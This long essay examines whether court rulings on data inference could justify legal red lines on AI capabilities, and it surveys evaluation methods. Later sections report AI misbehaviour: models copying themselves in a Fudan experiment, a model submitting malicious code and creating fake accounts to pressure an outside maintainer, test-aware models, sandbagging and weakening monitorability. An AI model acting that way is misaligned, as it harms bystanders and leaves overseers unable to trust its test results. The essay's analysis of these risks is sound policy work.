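Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

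The proposal's chances in Washington are uncertain. The Democrats, who want more regulation, take control of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton quotes the public affairs professor Steven Cohen, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was shaping the rules in its own favour. That suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but it does not show that the rules would be bad. The rules would also constrain established companies, which would have to ask permission to train their next models.

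### Objections to drawing lines at all

Critics say that many proposed red lines are too vague to enforce. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which favours red lines, acknowledges this problem with the ban on seeking power. A persuasive answer gives an AI system some influence, and an agent that requests more computing time to finish its user's work gains resources. The post suggests prohibiting any action that substantially increases a system's future ability to achieve goals. That is still very broad, because it could cover an agent that installs a useful program its user forgot to mention.

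Under the post's approach, drafters first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use examples to narrow the grey area between them. Lawyers work in much the same way, and the German judges described their three levels of police analysis without fixing the exact boundaries. But a police force that misjudges a boundary can delete the results and change its practice, whereas a developer may have spent a fortune on a model before learning which side of the line it falls on. Self-copying is easier to define than power-seeking, so it seems a better subject for a first agreement.

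Even that definition has been hard to apply. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They had given two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software tools and an instruction to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. Whether this crossed the IDAIS line, published nine months earlier, depends on whether the line covers copying that the researchers had approved and helped with.

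The experiment also leads to the objection that some red lines come too late. The leaders who signed the September appeal wrote that AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". These incidents may not have crossed the IDAIS line on cyberattacks, which requires serious financial losses or equivalent harm, but they show that the necessary skills already exist. If a treaty banned a capability that many systems already had, governments would have to withdraw those systems or ignore the treaty.

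Supporters reply that the world has banned things that already existed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, under which inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The comparison works fairly well for models that a company keeps on its own servers and can switch off, but badly for the two models in the Fudan experiment, because anyone could download them and no inspector can count the copies.

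The burden of proof creates a harder problem for supporters. The post on the OECD site concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. It compares these developers to operators of nuclear power plants, who must demonstrate a very low risk of failure before they start, whether or not anyone knows how to build a plant that safe. If governments applied that standard strictly now, they would halt most frontier development. Some supporters would welcome this, but those who want both strict rules and continued development, including Amodei, would have to accept a weaker standard of proof.

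Critics complain that companies move their own thresholds when the thresholds become inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to stop tracking persuasion as a separate category and to let itself relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic had promised not to train models beyond a certain level unless it had adequate safeguards ready. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in its revised policy in February 2026, partly because it saw little use in stopping alone while others went ahead.

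Companies can fairly say that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and that some revisions correct mistakes. But an outsider cannot easily tell a correction from a concession to competition. Supporters of red lines therefore argue for common, binding limits, which would at least remove the excuse that a rival moved first. Amodei agrees on that point, and writes that the "defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. Legislators can also move a line, as Germany's three attempts at data retention show, but they must do so in public, and a court may then review the result.

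## Whom the rules bind: states, companies and the duty to protect

The rulings on inference limit states, but private companies build frontier AI. Article 1(3) of Germany's Basic Law makes fundamental rights binding only on parliament, the executive and the courts. The EU Charter likewise addresses the EU's institutions and the member states. When the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the police-software laws in 2023, Palantir could keep selling its program. Customers could not file a constitutional complaint against a department store that ran the same program on them.

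German law has two ways around this obstacle. Civil courts must take fundamental rights into account when they apply private law, and the state has a duty to protect people from each other.

### A film boycott and an insurance form

The rule for civil courts dates from 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The film companies sued, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop because the Civil Code forbids deliberately harming others in an immoral way. Germany's Constitutional Court overturned that order. Neither Lüth nor the film companies were exercising state power, but the Hamburg judges were, so they had to interpret a vague word like "immoral" in the light of free speech.

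In 2006 the Constitutional Court applied the rule to personal data. A woman had claimed on her disability insurance, and the insurer wanted a blanket release from medical confidentiality. She offered to approve each enquiry separately, but the insurer refused to pay, and the civil courts sided with it. The Constitutional Court held that they had neglected her informational self-determination, since a customer cannot negotiate such terms. In 2019 it added that a company with a dominant position may have duties close to the state's own.

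That description might fit a large AI company. But the civil-law route usually starts with a dispute between particular parties, such as a customer and an insurer. Someone who fears that a model could help a terrorist has no contract with the developer, and would struggle to show that the danger threatens them specifically. This route can limit what a company infers about its customers, but it is poorly suited to prohibiting a capability.

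### When the state must protect people

A duty to protect is a state's constitutional obligation to shield people's rights from harm by private parties. In Germany it comes mainly from the right to life and physical integrity. Parliament normally chooses the means, and the Constitutional Court finds a breach only if the state has taken no precautions at all or its measures are manifestly unsuitable, completely inadequate or far short of the goal.

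The court has occasionally found such a breach. In 1975 it voided a law that legalised abortion in the first twelve weeks, and held that the state must protect unborn life, by criminal law if nothing else suffices. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority had turned rights against the state into a duty to punish. In December 2021 the court found that parliament had done nothing to stop doctors from disadvantaging disabled people if intensive-care beds ran out in the pandemic. It required parliament to act without delay but let it decide how.

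A German court could therefore conceivably require a prohibition. However, neither case depended on a disputed forecast about a new technology, and the judges have been far more cautious in cases that did.

### The reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces plutonium, which is highly toxic and can be used in nuclear weapons. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued. He lost in the local court, but the higher administrative court thought the Atomic Energy Act was too general for such a dangerous technology and asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament had to write more concrete rules.

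In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. It reasoned that the choice to permit nuclear power affects everyone's freedom and living conditions so deeply that only parliament may make it. Parliament had made that choice by passing the Act, which also covered breeder reactors.

The higher administrative court had also feared that an economy based on plutonium would endanger people's freedoms. The Constitutional Court replied that Kalkar was only a prototype, that parliament would not decide on large-scale use before the 1990s, and that nobody could yet know whether breeders would prove useful or harmful. It said judges should not replace the politicians' assessment with their own, because "legal criteria for such decisions do not exist". But where reasonable doubts remain, every branch of the state must try to recognise dangers early, and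 parliament must act again if they become likely.

The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The court compared this with two weaker standards. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, a regulator need only find out what most practising engineers accept, so the law lags behind new methods. If it refers to the "state of the art", general acceptance is not required. The Act went further than both by referring to current science. The German text of the decision adds that if engineers cannot yet build the protection that is scientifically necessary, the authority must refuse the licence.

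That standard would be severe if applied to AI, because a developer could not excuse a missing safeguard by saying that nobody knows how to build it. But the standard came from the statute, and no AI law that binds frontier developers has a comparable licensing rule.

The judges also defended the Act's vague wording as a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", because it let officials raise the requirements as knowledge advanced, whereas rigid rules would soon make people less safe. This reasoning counts against fixing an exact capability limit in a treaty. It also seems to conflict with the 2023 police ruling, which told parliament to write the essential limits into the statute itself. But vague wording in the police laws expanded the state's power, while in the Atomic Energy Act it increased what an operator had to do.

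### Why the court accepted a remaining risk

The Act did not permit any damage from the reactor, but it allowed a licence even if nobody could rule out an accident with certainty. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the possible harm, the lower it had to be. The court accepted this residual risk because human knowledge is limited. A state that demanded certainty could hardly license any technology, so citizens have to live with dangers that practical reason excludes, even though they remain logically possible.

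A court asked to ban an AI capability on the basis of *Kalkar* would probably leave the decision to parliament. The ruling is more useful to someone who wants parliament to act, as the later history of nuclear power shows. In 1982 a parliamentary commission split over whether to start the Kalkar reactor and published majority and minority recommendations (Deutscher Bundestag, *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982)). Builders finished the plant in 1985. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the plant never received an operating licence because the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991 for political reasons.

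After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the German parliament set dates for closing every nuclear power station in the country. The energy companies sued over their property rights. The German Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the law in *E.ON Kernkraft GmbH, RWE Power AG, Kernkraftwerk Krümmel GmbH & Co. oHG* (2016), but found that the companies were entitled to compensation for some of their losses. Austria had gone further in 1978, when it banned the use of nuclear fission for the power supply after its first plant was complete. The Austrian Constitutional Court (1983) found no breach of property rights, since the ban ruled out only one way of generating energy.

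So the courts that would not order a ban on a technology were willing to uphold one. This may be the most encouraging part of the case law for advocates of red lines, though it does not concern inference.

### A request to limit the collider

One claimant asked a court for something very like a capability limit. She was a German living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She feared that its new collider could create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a cap on collision energy, at a level older machines had already used safely, until somebody disproved the danger by experiment.

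The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear the complaint, but some of its principles favoured the complainant. The greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it needs to be before the state must act. A scientific project may go ahead only if an event of "apocalyptic" extent is practically excluded by the standards of current science and technology. If experts seriously discuss such a harm, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and may not take part in creating the risk.

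She failed because she had not made a coherent case that there was a danger. Most physicists who had studied the scenario considered it refuted. Even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it, and the court held that the state need not disprove every warning. The court also noted that judges can check whether the government assessed a risk responsibly, but cannot settle a scientific controversy.

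Courts elsewhere avoided the question. The European Court of Human Rights declined to stop the collider's launch in 2008, as Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported. In an American lawsuit, according to Tan's post for a student-edited technology law review, the US government argued that the claimant had no credible injury of his own, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. The same argument would apply equally well to a lawsuit about human extinction from AI.

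*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes the views of Eric Johnson, an American lawyer who believed that courts must be able to halt potentially dangerous physics experiments. Johnson argued that judges who cannot follow the physics can still ask whether the people vouching for an experiment's safety have a stake in the answer. Judges could ask the same about AI companies, which do much of their own safety testing.

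An AI claimant would have more scientific support than the woman in Zurich. Many leading researchers, and heads of the companies that build AI, have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, so a court could not easily dismiss their warnings as isolated. But the claimant would have to show that existing measures, including the EU's AI Act, are completely inadequate. Germany also has little control over a model that a company trains in California. The sentence about apocalyptic harm is probably the strongest support in German case law for an AI red line, but it comes from a three-judge chamber that rejected the complaint.

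### Freedom that a later law would take away

The climate order of 24 March 2021 is the best-known success for people who sued over a future danger. Germany's Climate Change Act required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The complainants, some of them children and some living in Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that this was too little.

The complainants' argument from the duty to protect failed in the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Climate Change* decision (2021). The court held that the state must protect life and health against climate risks, whoever causes them, and cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. But parliament had acted, and scientific estimates of the effects of 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming still varied widely. Citing *Kalkar*, the court left parliament considerable leeway, though it said that doing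 nothing except adapting to a hotter climate would have been completely inadequate.

The complainants won on another ground. The emissions allowed until 2030 would use up much of what Germany could still emit, so parliament would later have to restrict almost everything that involves burning fuel, from heating to travel. The court treated this as already affecting their freedom. Parliament had to spread the burden more fairly over time and set out, by the end of 2022, how emissions would fall after 2030. The existing targets remained in force meanwhile.

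Lawyers still argue about this idea of freedom over time. *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling*, a 2023 post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, ranks the order with the court's landmark decisions, such as Lüth. Behrendt's *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit* (2024) finds weaknesses in how the court constructed the guarantee.

The argument could also apply to AI. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help make a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. The state might then have to monitor laboratories and private computers far more closely to prevent an attack, so permissive rules today would reduce people's freedom later. The argument is serious because the lost freedom would be the privacy that the inference rulings protect.

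The judges in the German climate case could rely on an estimate of how much Germany may still emit and on Article 20a of the Basic Law, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. There is no comparable budget for AI, and the Basic Law has no article on it. Article 20a might cover an engineered organism. In a 2010 ruling on genetic engineering, the German Federal Constitutional Court stressed that parliament has a particular duty of care while the science on long-term effects is unsettled. But that ruling upheld strict rules that parliament had already passed. Even if an AI claimant won in the same way as the climate complainants, the court would probably order parliament to plan ahead, and parliament could comply without banning anything.

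### Credit scores and the companies that draw inferences

Legislators can extend limits on inference to companies without waiting for a court to do so. The GDPR and the AI Act's bans on certain inferences bind both companies and public authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect on them.

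Credit agencies long assumed that Article 22 applied to the banks. SCHUFA, the largest agency in Germany, calculates how likely people are to repay a debt and sells the scores to lenders. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

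The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, the customer would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would say it had decided nothing.

Suppose Nora Brandt, from the earlier examples, applies for a loan. Her SCHUFA score is low, and the bank's clerk refuses everyone with a low score. SCHUFA then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent or a statute with safeguards, and Brandt must normally be able to have a person review the result. If the clerk instead studies her payslips and often overrules the score, Article 22 may not apply.

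The judgment therefore regulates the company that draws the inference as well as the company that acts on it. This brings regulation closer to the maker of a system, but only when a customer relies heavily on the result. SCHUFA's ability to calculate scores remains lawful.

### The right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the Oxford scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law protects people's data much better than it protects them from conclusions drawn from that data, and they wanted stronger protection. In 2014, for instance, the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an asylum or residence file is not personal data, so applicants could not demand to see it under data protection law.

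Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or matter for an important decision but are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, and why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could later challenge an unreasonable inference.

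If a lender inferred from Brandt's night-time browsing that she was about to divorce, the inference might pass the reliability test and still fail the relevance test. The proposal's main attraction is that it can reject even a reliable inference, since a correct inference can be as harmful as a wrong one.

The proposal's weak point is the word "acceptable", because much of its meaning is left to regulators and courts, and companies would have to guess. Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove argue that nobody can check a forecast about a person's future at the time a company makes it, so a right to correct false data does little good. They want the law to treat forecasts separately from other inferences. Another objection is that the GDPR already requires processing to be fair and accurate, and that enforcing those duties would do much of what the new right is meant to achieve.

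Even in its full form, the right would be conditional, because a company that gave good reasons could draw the inference and build whatever system it needed to do so.

### The American Constitution

Most frontier developers are in the United States, where constitutional law offers even less support for a court-ordered ban. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had stolen a man's papers and passed them to prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the prosecutors use them because no official had taken part in the theft. *Carpenter* likewise limits how police obtain phone records but leaves the phone company free to analyse them.

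American courts do not recognise a general duty to protect. In *DeShaney* (1989), social workers received repeated reports that a father was beating his small son, but left the boy in his care until a beating caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the state had not violated the Constitution, because the Constitution limits what the government may do but does not guarantee safety from other people.

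A legislature could still ban a capability, but developers might challenge the ban under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent on inference is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and marketing use of pharmacy records showing what individual doctors prescribed. Data companies used these records to tell drug makers which doctors to approach. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Vermont because the law disfavoured particular speakers and a particular message. Jane Bambauer argues more broadly in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that collecting and analysing data deserve protection as ways of creating knowledge.

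Other rulings give the government more room to restrict publication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against publishing a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code could do. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had put together largely from public sources. This is the closest an American court has come to forbidding a dangerous inference that isn't about a person. The order ended months later, when the government dropped the case after others had published similar information.

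Courts have only begun to consider how the First Amendment applies to language models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects such output, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib replies that no person means to say what a model produces, so safety rules for outputs do not restrict anyone's speech. Alan Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion about model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as a message.

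How a court treats a capability ban may depend on how the legislature defines the capability. A law against systems that break into computer networks on their own targets conduct, much like the law in *Corley*, but a law against models that can explain how to make a pathogen targets the content of an answer. For the second kind, a court would probably require a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Preventing a pandemic is a compelling reason, so the law might survive, but its drafters would have to show that a milder rule, such as one on access, would not be enough. No American court appears to have ruled on a capability ban.

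### A company that set limits for the state

In 2026 a company tried to stop a government from using AI for surveillance, a reversal of the usual roles. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of its model Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused.

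On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Amodei defended the surveillance clause with an argument close to the German census judgment. He argued that American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of someone's whole life. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Both sides had a point. Elected officials, unlike a company, are accountable for such decisions. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and American law barely addresses inferences from purchased data.

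In court, the parties argued mainly about the label. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it two to one under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the department's stated reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum. A federal court in California had decided differently on a parallel designation under another law, because it considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

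Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that other American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

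The dispute shows that a limit on inference is fragile when it exists only in a contract. The government can look for another supplier, and a company under financial pressure can drop the clause. Kelber's worry that police software shifts power from the state to private firms also applies here, even though this firm used its power to protect privacy. In Germany, parliament would have to set such a limit, and people could ask a court to enforce it.

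Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the label remained in force.

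## The argument from inference rulings to capability bans

An advocate of capability red lines could turn the court rulings into an argument with four premises.

1. Courts have treated a power to infer as harmful before anyone misused it.
2. They responded with rules on the power itself, and made those rules stricter as its reach grew.
3. Dangerous AI capabilities share the features that worried the courts: scale, the removal of practical limits, the exposure of uninvolved people, and difficulty of scrutiny.
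4. Lawmakers can specify a capability, and inspectors can test for it, well enough to support a legal rule.

The conclusion is that legislators can model capability red lines on this case law. Because the argument works by analogy, someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion because of some other difference, such as that the rulings restrained states while a red line would restrain companies. "Model on" is also ambiguous. It could mean copying how courts reason or, more ambitiously, copying the kind of rule they adopted, which was seldom a ban.

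### A power that nobody has misused yet

Good evidence supports the first premise. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II*, for instance, the German court limited a data-mining power that no authority had used.

The main objection is that the courts were reviewing legal permissions. When a statute lets the police link their files, the people in those files have to accept it. A model's ability to design a pathogen does not make it legal to kill people by releasing one.

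The best reply is that a permission is dangerous when it removes the last effective obstacle to a harm. The statute keeps a law-abiding officer out of the files, so a parliament that relaxes it makes the search likely. A terrorist ignores the law anyway, but he is held back by not knowing how to make the weapon, and a capable model could give him that knowledge. In both cases somebody removes the obstacle well before the harm occurs.

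Two rulings strengthen this reply because they considered people who had no permission to access the data. The German retention judgment of 2010 required strong security for the stored records, and the judges in *Podchasov* feared that criminals would exploit an encryption back door. In both cases, however, a state had ordered companies to create the hazard. Nobody orders a developer to build a model that knows virology, so a claimant would have to rely on the state's duty to protect, which seldom requires a particular measure.

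The first premise also conflates harm that occurs before misuse with the risk of misuse. The census judges thought people would behave differently merely because officials might hold a profile of them, and that harm occurs before anyone uses the profile. A model that could help with a pathogen has no such effect on the people it endangers, most of whom have never heard of it, and it poses only a risk until someone misuses it. The law can restrict risks in advance too, but Poscher regards data protection as an exception among fundamental rights because it does so. The argument would have to extend that exception to other rights.

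### Conditions instead of bans

The second premise is true, but it omits that most of the courts' rules allowed inference under certain conditions. Even the strictest of the Federal Constitutional Court's three levels lets the police analyse data for a good enough reason.

An advocate of red lines can answer that a condition is useful only if somebody can enforce it at the moment of use. The German scheme relies on officers to record their reasons and on data protection officers to check them. A company can impose similar conditions while a model runs on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without giving a reason. The law therefore has to apply before publication, when a strict condition has much the same effect as a ban.

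This seems right for published weights, but it does not justify a ban on building the model unless someone is likely to steal it or its developer may lose control of it.

Judges have occasionally ruled out a method without weighing the individual case. *Ligue des droits humains*, for example, prohibits software that rewrites its own screening criteria without human review, even if it would identify a murderer. The ruling is a fair precedent for a categorical rule, but an engineer can switch off the rewriting and keep the rest of the program. A developer may be unable to remove a model's knowledge of pathogens without damaging its knowledge of biology in general.

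### Profiles and pathogens

The third premise depends on how closely the features match. Scale matches easily, since one model can serve millions of people. The removal of practical limits also matches well. Slow manual searches once protected bystanders in police files, and dangerous biology has been hard to misuse partly because laboratory skills take years to learn. A test called VCT is meant to measure how much of that skill a model has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes it as 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on the practical knowledge needed to work in a virology laboratory.

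Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models took unsanctioned actions against uninvolved outsiders during its cybersecurity tests in July (AISI, 2026). In the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. The maintainer had no connection to the test, just as a road accident witness has none to a burglary investigation, but the witness is exposed through data about her, while the maintainer was exposed through something the model did.

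AI, too, is hard to scrutinise. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Even with access to the evidence, researchers from both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

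The objection to the third premise is that the harms differ in kind. Informational self-determination protects the free development of the personality, whereas a pathogen kills people without anyone inferring anything about them. Much of the legal apparatus, including purpose limitation and the core area of private life, then does not apply to harms of this kind.

A capability ban needs a stronger justification than a limit on police analysis, because it restricts developers, researchers and their customers, who have fundamental rights to set against it. A limit on police analysis takes a power away from the state, which has no such rights. One could reply that if a threat to someone's personality justifies limits in advance, a threat to millions of lives surely does, but the greater harm has to outweigh a greater restriction of freedom.

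A better reply is to narrow the premise, because some AI capabilities threaten personality directly. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. A ban on deploying systems with "superhuman persuasion" based on psychological profiling gained notable support there, but not full consensus. Under the proposal, companies could not publicly release a system able to shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large share of its users.

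That rule needs hardly any analogy, because the system would infer what a person is susceptible to and use that against them, which is close to what the census judges feared from the state. So the third premise is strongest for persuasion and surveillance, where the inference itself causes the harm, and weakest for weapons, which are what most campaigners worry about.

### A list of databases and a test of abilities

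The fourth premise is about whether anyone can apply the rule. Limits on police data are fairly easy to enforce. A statute could let Hesse's platform use the law enforcement database (POLAS) and the preventive database (CRIME-ST), but not the case management system (ComVor), which includes witnesses. An inspector could check compliance by looking at which databases the software is connected to.

A rule that no model may give people with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon is much harder to check. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes three methods. In automated tests, the model answers a fixed set of questions. LAB-Bench, one such test, has more than 2,400 questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In uplift trials, researchers measure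 how much better people perform with the model than without it. The paper finds automated tests broad and repeatable but poor at imitating the repeated exchanges of a real attempt, and it calls the whole field methodologically immature.

| | A list of databases and methods | A capability evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the inspector examines | The software's connections and functions | What the model does when skilled testers push it |
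| Form of the result | Usually yes or no | A score, or a difference between groups of people |
| What makes the result out of date | A new database or update | A better prompt, or new tools for the model |
| Meaning of a negative result | The police cannot use the data that way | The testers did not bring out the ability |
| Who sets the limit | Parliament | So far, mostly the developer |

Lists have their own problems, since lawyers still argue about what "self-learning" covers. But the row on negative results shows a disadvantage of capability tests. A red line requires somebody to show that an ability is absent, and stronger models need harder and more expensive tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a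 million dollars.

Outsiders can check few of the existing tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions a review of companies' model reports, none of which met standard criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. It also notes that companies define and test their thresholds quite differently.

Limits on the computing power used in training are the AI rules most like a list of databases. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Inspectors can check such a number fairly easily, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than its abilities. Experts at the London meeting pointed out that better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing.

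*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) offers a way around this. Its proposed standards for research papers would apply above a computing threshold, and also to any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result. Legislators could similarly base a rule on whether a developer ran such a test, which is easier to establish than what its model can do. They would then have to make testing compulsory, or developers could escape the rule by not testing.

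### Measuring a general ability

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI models can do, is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that rate continued, horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a parliament might take to amend a statute.

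If a law prohibited models with a time horizon above 24 hours, a developer whose model narrowly exceeded the limit would have good grounds to sue, because the measurements are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent however it is calculated, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured 27 hours could then really be about 12 or about 62. METR's own range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

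Graded limits would also be tricky. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more generally that test scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another.

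METR had more trouble with tasks that require judgement and cannot be checked automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. This is a serious problem for a red line on self-improvement, because choosing what to research next is work of this kind.

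### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a police database, a model may notice that it is being inspected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic also looked for signs of such suspicion inside the released model. It linked the suspicion to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

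Both figures come from tests of behaviour. They undermine a ban on behaviour more than a capability red line, because someone testing for a capability tries to force it out and doesn't need to know how the model would act if left alone. But a capability test fails if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, warns of this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

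A model that notices it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between noticing a test and behaving differently in openly available models, though it studied the change in behaviour in depth for just one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using game theory to design tests for systems that understand their situation. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, and legislators could require that access.

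They should not count on testing to get easier, though. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

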